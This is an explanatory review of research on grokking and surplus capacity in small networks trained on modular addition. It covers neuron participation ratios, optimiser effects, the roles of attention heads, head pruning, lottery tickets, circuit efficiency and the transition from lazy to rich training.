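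The effect does not require Adam's rescaling, because the MLPs of Sager and colleagues also had a participation ratio of only 0.53 when trained using gradient descent with momentum. With AdamW, however, the reference network's ratio reached 0.91, and equalisation raised it only to 0.96. Most of the gap between 154 and 254 neurons therefore depends on a choice of weight decay that differs from the standard model's.

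### Why larger groups keep the concentration

Equalisation gives each neuron its own correction factor. Sager and colleagues also tried one factor for each group of neurons, chosen so that every group had the same average gradient size. Suppose one pair of neurons has gradients of size 8 and 2, and another has 4 and 1. The pairs average 5 and 2.5, and scaling both to the overall average of 3.75 gives each pair gradients of 6 and 1.5. Within each pair, one neuron's gradient is still four times the other's. Equalisation would give all four neurons a gradient of 3.75.

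The participation ratio was 0.99 when each neuron had its own factor, 0.75 when pairs shared one, and 0.70 when groups of four did. For groups of eight or more, it was close to the reference value of 0.60, probably because most large groups contain a similar mixture of strong and weak neurons, so their averages hardly differ and the common factor has little effect.

Sager and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that ordinary training multiplies all the neurons' weights by the same factor, so their ratios never change. Equalised training adds the same amount to each, so the initial differences fade. With group factors, the ratios within a group persist. This model reproduces the shape of the results, but it has no weight decay, so it can't explain the experiment in which adjusting the decay alone was enough.

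Not every optimiser that normalises each neuron separately spreads the computation. Adam-mini uses one scaling factor per neuron but applies it to both the gradient and the coupled decay, so the ratio between them stays the same. Its participation ratio was 0.59, the same as Adam's. Lion gives every neuron an update of equal size, and its participation ratio was 0.54.

Sager and colleagues tried eight optimisers in place of Adam, and seven produced ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. The eighth, Nero, normalises each neuron's gradient and reached 0.99. But Nero also ran without weight decay, whereas the other seven used coupled decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalising per neuron. The group experiment is better evidence because it changes only the grouping.

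*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with Muon, an optimiser that normalises whole weight matrices. Some neurons kept getting very small updates and became dead, but a variant that also normalises each neuron left none dead.

### Tolerance of deletion and speed of adaptation

A network should lose less accuracy from random damage if more neurons share the computation. Sager and colleagues deleted between 0% and 80% of the first-layer neurons at random, without retraining. Averaged over that range, test accuracy was 67% for the reference network and 77% for the equalised one. When they deleted the neurons with the largest outgoing norms first, the averages were 33% and 58%. In a third test, they removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the reference network and 61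 in the equalised one.

A simple model explains the direction of the result. If every neuron adds a non-negative amount to the right answer's score, deleting half of them at random makes the remaining score vary, relative to its average, by

1 / √(effective neuron count)

The counts based on removing single neurons, 108 and 205, give about 10% for the reference network and 7% for the equalised one. How the network came to be spread out does not seem to matter. Sager and colleagues forced the outgoing norms to be nearly equal without changing the gradients, and the network tolerated as much random deletion as it did under equalisation.

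The concentrated reference network adapts faster than the equalised one when the task changes. After training both networks on addition, Sager and colleagues continued training them on subtraction. The reference network took 640 epochs to reach 90% test accuracy, and the equalised one took 1,540. A network trained from scratch took 1,410, so learning addition first gave the equalised network no head start.

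The nearly unused neurons explain much of this difference. In a separate set of runs, removing them from the reference network hardly affected its addition but lengthened its adaptation to subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. The equalised network took 1,480, so the removed neurons account for about two thirds of the gap. They gave the network room to build new features without disturbing the old ones.

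This spare capacity helps only with some tasks. Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but needs different combinations of the two inputs. A network can compute (a + b + 7) mod 31 by keeping its existing features and changing only how it reads them out. Both networks learned this task in just over 200 epochs, compared with 1,356 from scratch. Earlier training on addition slowed both networks down when they learned multiplication.

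### Transformers that are already spread out

The contrast between 154 and 254 neurons does not appear in the standard transformer. Sager and colleagues trained a close copy of it, with the same modulus, number of heads, MLP width, optimiser and training share. Its MLP had a participation ratio of 0.955, or about 489 effective neurons out of 512, both without intervention and with equalisation. A version with modulus 97 gave similar results, and in one of twice the width, equalisation raised the ratio only from 0.90 to 0.92.

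The copy may not be exact, because Nanda and colleagues used no layer normalisation, while the description by Sager and colleagues implies that their version includes it. The figure of 0.955 is also based on outgoing norms alone, and neurons with similar norms can do very different things. In the MLPs trained with AdamW, the norms were nearly even, but between 20 and 50 neurons were active on every input and only added a constant to the logits. The result is still a strong reason not to assume that a third of the standard model's neurons are idle, but it does not show that the model needs all 512, because many neurons with similar norms can carry the same frequency.

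A transformer with a much wider MLP did become concentrated. With 4,096 neurons and modulus 31, its participation ratio was 0.61, or about 2,500 effective neurons. Equalisation raised the ratio to 0.99, or about 4,070 effective neurons, and test accuracy was 100% in both cases. This network used AdamW, so coupled decay cannot be the cause. Sager and colleagues trace the concentration to ε, a constant (here 10⁻⁸) that Adam adds to the typical gradient size to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training, the gradients of the MLP's incoming weights became far smaller than ε. Adam then no longer scaled them up to full-sized steps, which again put neurons with small gradients at a disadvantage.

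Adjusting ε separately for each neuron raised the ratio to 0.98. But equalising the gradients while holding their ratio to ε fixed still gave 0.82, so this explanation accounts for only about half of the effect. The gradients became that small only because AdamW was decaying all parameters, including those of layer normalisation. When Sager and colleagues applied decay only to the weight matrices, which they describe as the usual practice, the wide transformer had a ratio of 0.82 with no other intervention. Equalisation raised it to 0.91, although one of the ten equalised runs failed to generalise. Width alone therefore does not produce the strong concentration seen in the first version.

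The type of weight decay made a similar difference in a 30-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. Adam with coupled decay left 24% of the model's MLP units nearly unused. Balancing each unit's decay against its gradient reduced that to 1.3%. AdamW without balancing left 0.9% nearly unused and gave a lower loss than either of the other two methods.

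## What surplus attention heads do

Even with only four attention heads, the standard model has two that share a frequency. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues analyse each head separately and conclude that two of the four multiply waves, while the others mainly amplify the input waves.

### Four heads and three frequencies

Because each head divides nearly all its weight between a and b, its pattern is a single number for each pair, the weight A on a, with about 1 − A left for b. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula

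A ≈ 0.5 + α[cos(wa) − cos(wb)] + β[sin(wa) − sin(wb)]

where w = 2πk/113, and each head has its own k, α and β:

| Head | Frequency k | α | β | Variance explained | Waves the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.0% | Almost only frequency 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.5% | All five key frequencies |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.1% | Almost only frequency 52 |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.9% | All five key frequencies |

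The formula follows from how the heads compute their scores. The token at "=" never changes, so a head's score for a number is an entry in a table of 113 stored values. In each head, those values approximately follow a single wave. A softmax over two scores depends only on the difference between them, and it is close to a straight line over the range the model uses. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the softmax with the best-fitting line, the loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

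For 100 + 50, the formula gives head 0 a weight of 2% on the 100 and 98% on the 50. Head 1 puts 81% of its weight on the 100, and head 3 puts 20%. The coefficients of heads 1 and 3 are nearly equal and opposite, so their weights on the first number add up to about 1 for every pair.

### Moving and multiplying

Let V(x) be what a head writes into the residual stream when all its weight is on the number x. Ignoring the learned position markers, its output is

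A·V(a) + (1 − A)·V(b) = ½[V(a) + V(b)] + (A − ½)[V(a) − V(b)]

The first term on the right moves both numbers to the "=" position and adds them. A head with fixed, equal attention would do the same. The second term multiplies two quantities that depend on a and b, and requires learned attention.

The multiplying terms in heads 1 and 3 should nearly cancel, because A − ½ has opposite signs in the two heads and Nanda and colleagues describe what the two heads write as almost the same. Together the heads then output V(a) + V(b), as one head with fixed attention and double the output would. The cancellation is not fully established, because the comparison covers the sizes of the waves the heads write, not their directions in the residual stream. If the directions differed, some multiplication would remain.

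Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and the network uses heads 1 and 3 to compensate. Besides amplifying, these heads must be the main route by which frequencies 14, 41 and 42 reach the "=" position, because that position starts with no information about a or b, and heads 0 and 2 write almost only their own frequencies.

A smaller network could therefore use one head in place of this pair, but deleting either head from the trained network would probably do harm. Without head 3, head 1 would deliver 81% of the 100 and 19% of the 50, and the imbalance would differ for every sum. This prediction follows from the published coefficients. Nanda and colleagues did not test it, because they ablated the heads only as a group.

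Heads 0 and 2 do multiply. For a head that writes the same frequency it uses in its pattern, the second term works out as

γ · [1 − cos(w(a − b))] · [cos(θ − φ) − cos(w(a + b) + θ + φ)]

in each direction the head writes along. Here γ and θ are the size and phase of the attention wave, and φ is the phase of the written wave, with its height set to 1. The last bracket contains the wave in a + b that the rotation algorithm needs.

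The factor 1 − cos(w(a − b)) is zero when a = b, where it makes no difference how the head divides its attention. It is largest when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the Pizza algorithm fails. At frequency 35, for example, the numbers 100 and 50 are nearly opposite, so the signal from their midpoint is only 4% of its maximum, while the multiplying term is at 99.8% of its maximum. This makes it more plausible that a modest amount of multiplication by attention could correct the sums that averaging gets wrong, although the formula does not show how much the standard model relies on it.

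### Whether the patterns have to be learned

Attention has to move the numbers to "=", but the constant-attention networks of Zhong and colleagues show that it doesn't have to multiply them. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained both a one-layer transformer with four heads and a separate four-layer MLP with no attention on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the table. The MLP receives the sum of the two embeddings, so it doesn't need attention to bring the numbers together.

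All five runs of each network generalised. On average, the transformer generalised 50,800 steps after fitting the training pairs, and the MLP 45,600 steps after. These delays are weak evidence about which architecture learns faster, because the two networks used different optimisers and weight decay. The MLP's success does confirm that neurons can do the multiplying without attention.

The standard model also has no head with a pattern at frequency 14 or 41, so its neurons have to produce the useful products at those frequencies. The resulting waves are not consistently worse. The predicted waves in a + b explain 97.0% of the variance in the signals the neurons send to the answers at frequency 41 and about 93% at frequency 14, compared with 96.5% to 96.8% at frequency 35, where head 0 helps.

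Zeroing all the heads removes both the moving and the multiplying, so the resulting loss of 24.3 does not show how much the learned patterns matter. Zeroing can also raise the loss without removing any information. When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the connection that carries the "=" position's initial values past the heads, the loss rose to 19.1. Those values are the same for every sum, so the network lost only a constant that its neurons depended on. Mean ablation would have kept that constant.

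Setting every A to ½ would be a cleaner test of the learned patterns, because the heads could no longer multiply but would still deliver both numbers. If the answers stayed correct, the patterns in the standard model would only add margin. If accuracy fell, that would show that this network depends on them, though other networks might not.

Two studies of training give some indirect evidence. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reports that, in its small transformers, attention already had the leading role during memorisation, and that the waves that became useful for new examples acted mainly through the final MLP. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) measures how similar the heads' attention patterns are. In its main run, the similarity score rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held. The heads were most alike as the network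 began to generalise, which suggests that generalisation can begin without strongly differing patterns, but a correlation in one run cannot establish this.

### Attention without neurons

Transformers can also do without the MLP and use attention for all the computation. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained attention-only models with several layers on a related task. Each input has 32 positions and contains one to six scattered markers, each followed by a value. The model must learn to pick out these values, ignoring the rest of the input, and add them modulo 8 or 16.

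Xu studied how the weights moved during training. Each attention matrix contains 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, so every saved copy is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the saved points vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Xu typically needed three or four directions to cover 90% of the variance. The number was similar across random starting points, but the directions differed.

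Xu concludes that the core computation takes place in a few dimensions and that the many others absorb interference between training updates. Models with added MLPs generalised less well with comparable training and showed no clear collapse onto three or four dimensions, although Xu gives no dimension count for them. The standard model has an MLP, so Xu's result does not carry over to it.

A path can look low-dimensional even when it has no purpose. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in 2018 that the principal components of a plain random walk also concentrate its variance in a few directions. Every point on the walk includes all the steps before it, so nearby points are alike and the slow overall movement dominates. For a long walk in a very large space, the kth direction has a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance:

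| Directions counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 61% | 76% | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% |

By Xu's measure, a random walk would have six dimensions, even if it could move in many thousands. The three or four found for training is lower, but training also drifts in a general direction, and a straight line has only one dimension. If steady drift supplied a little over a quarter of the variance and a random walk supplied the rest, the measure would be four. If drift supplied a little over two fifths, it would be three.

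Xu does compare another measurement with a random baseline, the difference that arises when the model trains on the same two batches in opposite orders. The main directions of the path captured nearly ten times as much of this difference as randomly chosen directions did early in training, and about twice as much late in training. This is reasonable evidence that the directions are related to the training updates. More than 92% of the difference lay outside them, but this is less informative because a few directions in so large a space would miss most of almost any difference.

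The low dimension count alone is weak evidence about surplus parameters. A better control would keep the length of every recorded step, randomise its direction, and count the dimensions again. Even a clear difference between the two counts would describe how the weights moved during training, not how many the finished model needs.

### Networks with more heads

No known study reverse-engineers a modular-addition transformer with many more than four heads in a layer. The closest is *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a network of 48 layers with eight heads each, 384 heads in total. Its tasks are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The published sizes imply about 151 million parameters in the layers, or 32,000 per training example, but the parameter count given in the text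 is above 1.5 billion.

To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the network on one sum, replaced that head's output with its output from a different sum, and recorded how far the logits shifted towards the other sum's answer. After 1,000 steps, when the network had memorised its examples, heads with large effects were scattered across all the layers. By step 100,000, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers. Bypassing the heads in the middle layers barely changed accuracy, while bypassing early or late ones greatly reduced it.

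This is good evidence that a very deep network can leave many heads without an important role, though how many is less certain. The main text reports 16 idle layers, or a third of the heads, but an appendix reports around 40, or five sixths. The main text also leaves unclear whether the researchers bypassed the middle layers one at a time or all together. If they bypassed them one at a time, the remaining layers might have compensated for the missing one. The embedding formed a ring and used a few dominant frequencies, but Zhang and colleagues do not match frequencies to individual heads. Since the surplus heads here come mostly from extra layers, the study does not show what 64 heads in a single layer would do.

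*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) varies the number of heads directly, but its task is ordinary five-digit addition, which has carries instead of the wrap-around. The model can learn the task with two, three or four heads. With two, each head seems to handle several jobs. With three, the attention patterns do not overlap, and removing any head raises the loss. With four, two heads have the same pattern, but removing either raises the loss. The paper's explanation is that the extra head takes over part of an existing job, which is possible because the heads' outputs are added together. Heads 1 and 3 of the standard model also share a job, but their patterns are opposite.

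Larger sets of heads can specialise by task. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) trained models to predict the output of number generators based on modular arithmetic. In the last layer, removing head 0 or head 6 greatly reduced accuracy on one kind of generator and hardly affected another, while removing head 3 or head 5 had the opposite effect. That model had several kinds of sequence to handle, so specialised heads were more useful there than they would be in a network that only adds two numbers.

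*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how such differences arise, in which the heads start unspecialised and then align in turn with different directions in the data. The model is not about modular addition, but it gives a reason to examine heads throughout training, since two heads that end up different may have started out interchangeable.

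### Head pruning in language models

Researchers first noticed surplus heads in language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel and colleagues removed heads from a translation model with 16 per layer and from BERT, a text-processing model with 144 in total. They removed one head at a time, and then all but one in a layer. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Kadem and Zheng summarise the finding as a mixture of specialised heads and massive redundancy. The heads with the largest attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

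More recent work tests whether one can choose a smaller number of heads before training. In *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) trained small four-layer transformers with either 10 or 32 heads per layer, keeping head size fixed. They hypothesised that a layer can use only about as many heads as there are independent directions in which text representations vary. They chose 10 based on a faulty early estimate of the number of directions, and the corrected estimate, made after that choice, was about nine. Accuracy with 10 and 32 heads was 82.1% and 82.0% at judging whether film reviews were positive, and 70.5% and 70.4% at recognising paraphrases.

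They also pruned the 32-head models, keeping the 10 heads in each layer whose removal did the most harm:

| Model for judging reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 heads | 82.0% |
| Pruned to 10 heads | 71.7% |
| Pruned to 10 heads, then retrained | 81.5% |
| 10 heads from the start | 82.1% |

The model could have learned the task without the other 22 heads, but it did use them, since removing them lowered performance by ten percentage points until the remaining heads had adjusted. Boya and colleagues tested only two head counts, so they can't say whether six would have been enough, or whether their estimate of nine directions was related to the result.

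### An experiment with many heads

The evidence about what surplus heads do in modular addition therefore comes from one four-head network and from analogies with deeper networks or other tasks. A direct test would train networks with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 heads, each from several random starting points, using the standard model's modulus, training fraction and optimiser.

An experiment on surplus heads would need two series of networks. In one, the heads would share a total of 128 numbers, so each head would shrink from 32 numbers in the standard model to two in the 64-head network. In the other, every head would keep its 32 numbers, and the attention parameters would grow from 65,536 with four heads to about a million with 64. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) reports that transformers got worse beyond a certain number of heads when the heads had to shrink,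 but kept improving when head size was fixed. In modular addition, each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so a head with two numbers can carry only one frequency in full, while a head with 32 has room for all five frequencies.

Researchers could fit the attention formula to each head and measure which frequencies the head writes and how strongly. With 64 heads and about five key frequencies, most heads would have to repeat another head's frequency, mix several or do almost nothing. Besides ablating single heads, researchers would need to remove whole groups that share a frequency, in case some heads are duplicates. They could also try replacing pairs such as heads 1 and 3 with a single fixed-attention head.

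Finally, they could set all the attention patterns in a trained network to ½ and compare the results with networks trained under constant attention from the start. If the first network failed and the others did not, it would have come to depend on multiplication by attention during training.

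## What grokking shows about surplus parameters

A network comes to depend on particular heads, neurons and frequencies during training. The grokking delay makes this process easier to follow, because the standard model fits its training pairs thousands of epochs before it can correctly add pairs it hasn't seen. With about 59 parameters per training pair, it has room for both a memorised table and an addition algorithm at the same time.

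### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the five key frequencies of the finished model to analyse its training. At each stage they split the logits into waves and computed two losses.

The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies are kept. It measures how well the network would do using the rotation algorithm alone. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. This removal should barely affect memorised answers, which are spread over all the frequencies, but it should make a network that relies on rotation do badly.

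| | Memorisation, to epoch 1,400 | Circuit formation, to 9,400 | Cleanup, to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training loss is flat but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly uses the key frequencies to answer the same training pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls gradually in this phase and sharply during cleanup. The power in the embedding also becomes much more concentrated in a few frequencies during cleanup.

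Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. They can use the measures to describe a transition afterwards, but acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when one will happen.

### Why test accuracy jumps late

On a held-out pair, the memorising weights produce logits unrelated to the right answer. The network answers correctly only when the margin from the waves exceeds this interference.

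Suppose the interference puts some wrong answer 30 logits ahead of the right one, and the waves have grown enough to favour the right answer by 3. The test loss falls only from about 30 to 27, and the answer is still wrong. The restricted loss leaves out the interference, so it falls from 4.7, the value for guessing, to about 1.9 if all the wrong answers tie. The algorithm can therefore be well developed before it changes any test answer.

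During cleanup, the waves keep growing and the interference shrinks until the waves are larger. The waves give every pair the same margin, by the rotation formula, so many test pairs should become correct at around the same time. The numbers in this example are invented, but the order of events matches the measurements.

Weight decay alone does not explain why the interference lasts so long. Unopposed, decay would shrink a weight in the standard model to about one three-thousandth of its size over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The training loss must therefore have kept restoring the memorising weights until the waves could fit the training data in their place.

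### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason for the takeover. It defines a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Once the model gets every training answer right, larger logits still reduce the training loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A more efficient circuit can produce the same logits with a smaller weight decay penalty, so it should end up stronger.

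On this account, grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. Both gave the right answers on the training data, but one gave wrong answers with high confidence on all other inputs. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. When the correct table needed less norm but strengthened more slowly, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed more norm, the test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient, but not that real networks meet them.

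The theory's main prediction for real networks is that memorising should be the more efficient solution below some *critical dataset size*. Each additional pair gives a memorising circuit more to store, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows, while the rotation algorithm's efficiency should stay the same because it already handles the new pair.

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, so that there was no rule to learn. To isolate generalisation, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' norm came from the rotation algorithm's waves. As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits when trained on more data, and the generalising networks did not.

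Efficiency varied considerably between random starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that different key frequencies may explain part of the variation. This is plausible, since the rotation formula gives some sets of frequencies a larger margin than others at the same strength.

A more surprising prediction was that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was smaller than a certain size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, although the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. This threshold for *ungrokking*, as they call it, hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because decay penalises both circuits by the same rule. They found similar behaviour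 on other tasks.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, which they call *semi-grokking*, and one of these reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, and clear cases were rare.

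The critical size gives a different way to judge surplus parameters. A network as large as the standard model has about 150 parameters per training pair with 1,500 pairs and 59 with 3,830, so it has more than enough parameters to memorise either set. More data increases the weight norm needed to memorise long before the network runs out of parameters. The result also suggests that the standard model trained on 20% of the table, which had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, may just have needed longer training.

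### Grokking without weight decay

The theory relies on weight decay, but some networks grok without it, including the division network of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favours solutions with a small norm, though less strongly than weight decay does.

Researchers disagree about whether the norm causes generalisation at all. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) summarises the dispute. In an earlier account, Omnigrok, a network generalises when weight decay has brought its norm down to a certain range. If the norm shrinks exponentially, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the starting norm to the target norm, and doubling the decay rate halves the delay. But Golechha reported grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm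 was increasing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the correlation between the norm and generalisation is common but its cause is still unclear.

Some of the supporting evidence may also come from unusual training settings. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) re-examined a case of grokking on handwritten digits that occurred only when the starting weights were more than four times the normal size and the training set was limited to 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The network's internal features got worse during the delay before it generalised, and there was no delay under standard training.

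### Sparse and dense subnetworks

If a network holds two solutions, they may also use different neurons. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) tested this on sparse parity, not modular addition. The input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. The MLP had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, with 42,000 parameters in total, and was trained on 1,000 examples.

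They removed neurons in order of incoming weight, smallest first, and recorded the fewest they could keep without changing the network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalise. Across five runs, the final subnetwork had 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. Shortly before this drop, the weights of these few neurons began to grow rapidly, while the neurons that had dominated during memorisation shrank towards zero.

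The final sizes match those of two networks that Merrill and colleagues constructed by hand, one with six neurons and one with eight. They also constructed one with four, which training never produced. Grokking therefore made the circuit much smaller, but not as small as possible.

The dense subnetwork that comes first may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on addition. Before grokking, its test accuracy matched the share of test pairs that become training pairs when the two numbers are swapped, so the network had apparently already learned that a + b equals b + a.

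The same effect explains why one of the MLPs in Manir and Rupa's study stayed at 19.9% test accuracy during the delay. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give 1%. The MLP adds the two embeddings, so it always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. With 20% of the table in the training set, about 19.8% of the test pairs should have their swapped version in that set. A network that had memorised the training set would get these pairs right without learning any arithmetic.

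The parity result carries over only partly to modular addition. In the MLPs of Sager and colleagues, the effective neuron count fell during the delay, but only to about 60% of the layer, not to a handful of neurons.

### Lottery tickets from grokked networks

A *lottery ticket* is a small part of a network that can learn the task on its own from its original starting weights. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, looked for such tickets in networks trained on addition modulo 67. They counted each pair of numbers only once, regardless of order, so no test pair was a training pair with its numbers swapped. Their main network was an MLP with 48 neurons, and they also trained a transformer.

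In one experiment, researchers trained the full network until it generalised, deleted the 60% of its weights that were closest to zero, and reset the others to their starting values. When they retrained this reduced network, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. If they chose which weights to delete before epoch 25,000, when the full network had not yet fully generalised, the reduced network did not fully generalise either.

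A ticket has a smaller norm and fewer weights than the full network, so either difference might have removed the delay. Minegishi and colleagues shrank the starting weights of a full network until its norm matched the ticket's, and it still generalised much later than the ticket. They also pruned networks to the same sparsity before training, using three established methods and random deletion, and none generalised as fast as the ticket. Which weights were kept therefore mattered, at least in these networks.

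The ticket was not necessarily a ready-made circuit that the original network only had to uncover, because the weights to keep are chosen using a network that has already solved the problem, and that choice carries information about the solution. If a neuron's final weights follow a wave, for instance, the weights nearest zero lie where the wave crosses zero, so the pattern of deletions shows where the crossings are. This may be why the ticket's weights were already clearly periodic after 2,000 epochs, when the full network's weights still looked random.

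In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorised its training pairs. They froze its weights and trained only the choice of which ones to delete. The table compares this with ordinary training under weight decay, and with a combination of the two:

| Training after memorisation | Test accuracy at epoch 600 | At epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 53% | 100% |
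| Deletions only | 68% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 100% |

The memorising network therefore contained a subnetwork that could add most new pairs. Memorisation may have contributed nothing to it, because a network with thousands of weights has an enormous number of subnetworks, and earlier work had found good ones in networks with random weights. Repeating the search on an untrained network would show whether memorisation mattered.

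### When a wide network keeps its initial features

Surplus width can also make it harder to learn the algorithm. With the usual starting weights, a very wide network can fit its training data by changing each weight only slightly. Its output then stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In *lazy* training, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed list of features for the input x, and training changes only the weight given to each feature. Training is called *rich* when the features themselves change. In the lazy case, the answer to a new pair depends on its similarity to each training pair, measured by the dot product of their feature lists. This similarity function is the neural tangent kernel.

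Such fixed similarities are nearly useless for modular addition. In a network with separate random weights for each number in each position, the similarity between two pairs, averaged over those weights, depends only on whether they have the same first number or the same second number. The sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 have the same answer but differ in both positions, so they are no more similar than 5 + 4 and 70 + 20.

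Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, use this symmetry to prove that a network whose features stay fixed must train on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples to generalise, however large the modulus. They also prove that a two-layer network of squaring neurons can fit its training data with fixed features at realistic widths, so fitting the data gives little reason to expect generalisation.

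Learning new features reduces the amount of data required. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for networks with a large margin relative to their largest weight, a fraction of the table proportional to 1/p^(1/3) is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the modulus eight times larger therefore halves this fraction. The theorem is not about transformers, but it is consistent with the standard model showing no delay at p = 401, where 30% of the table is more data relative to this threshold than at smaller moduli.

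Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a late transition out of lazy training. They expect grokking when the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts in the lazy regime, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not immediately. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes what happens after this transition. An overparameterised network has a continuous family of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Training quickly reaches one of them, then drifts slowly through others towards a smaller norm.

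The experiments broadly support this account. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernel hardly changed before the networks fitted their training pairs and changed drastically afterwards. Shrinking the starting weights eliminated the delay. *Position* (2025) lists other methods that work by making the network less lazy, such as scaling down its output or scaling up the target values.

But the features do change somewhat during the delay. Chou and colleagues measured how many random dimensions they needed to keep the different answers separable, and better-organised features need fewer. In MLPs and transformers trained on three tasks, including addition modulo 113, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test data came before generalisation began. Meanwhile, the final layer adjusted mainly to the training examples. This early change is more consistent with the gradual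 circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues observed than a sudden switch from lazy to rich training would be.

Whether a network stays lazy depends on its starting weights, output scale and regularisation as well as its width. Sager and colleagues found that even their widest MLPs generalised. The theory of infinitely wide networks can also fail to predict what finite ones learn. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) reports that networks trained on modular arithmetic developed features absent from the standard infinite-width limit.

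### Depth, width and regularisation

Recent experiments do not give a simple rule for how a network's size affects grokking. The third row of this table is the MLP that Manir and Rupa compared with a transformer. They also trained three other kinds, with five runs of each:

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
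| 2 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4 | 72,000 steps |
| 4 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 | 45,600 steps |
| 8, with shortcuts between layers | 512 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3 | 33,333 steps |

The study concludes that deeper networks need stabilising features such as shortcuts and layer normalisation, but the third row shows that four layers can work without either. Width, learning rate and weight decay change together in that row, so it does not show which one made the difference, and the study does not test width on its own.

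Manir and Rupa also offer two explanations for the failure in the second row, that the memorised solution was too entrenched or that strong weight decay prevented the networks from memorising at all. The second fits their results better, because they list no time at which these networks fitted the training data.

The effect of the activation function also depends on the other settings. The networks in the table use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Switching to ReLU lengthened the average delay in the third configuration to 196,800 steps, but in the second it allowed two of the five networks to generalise.

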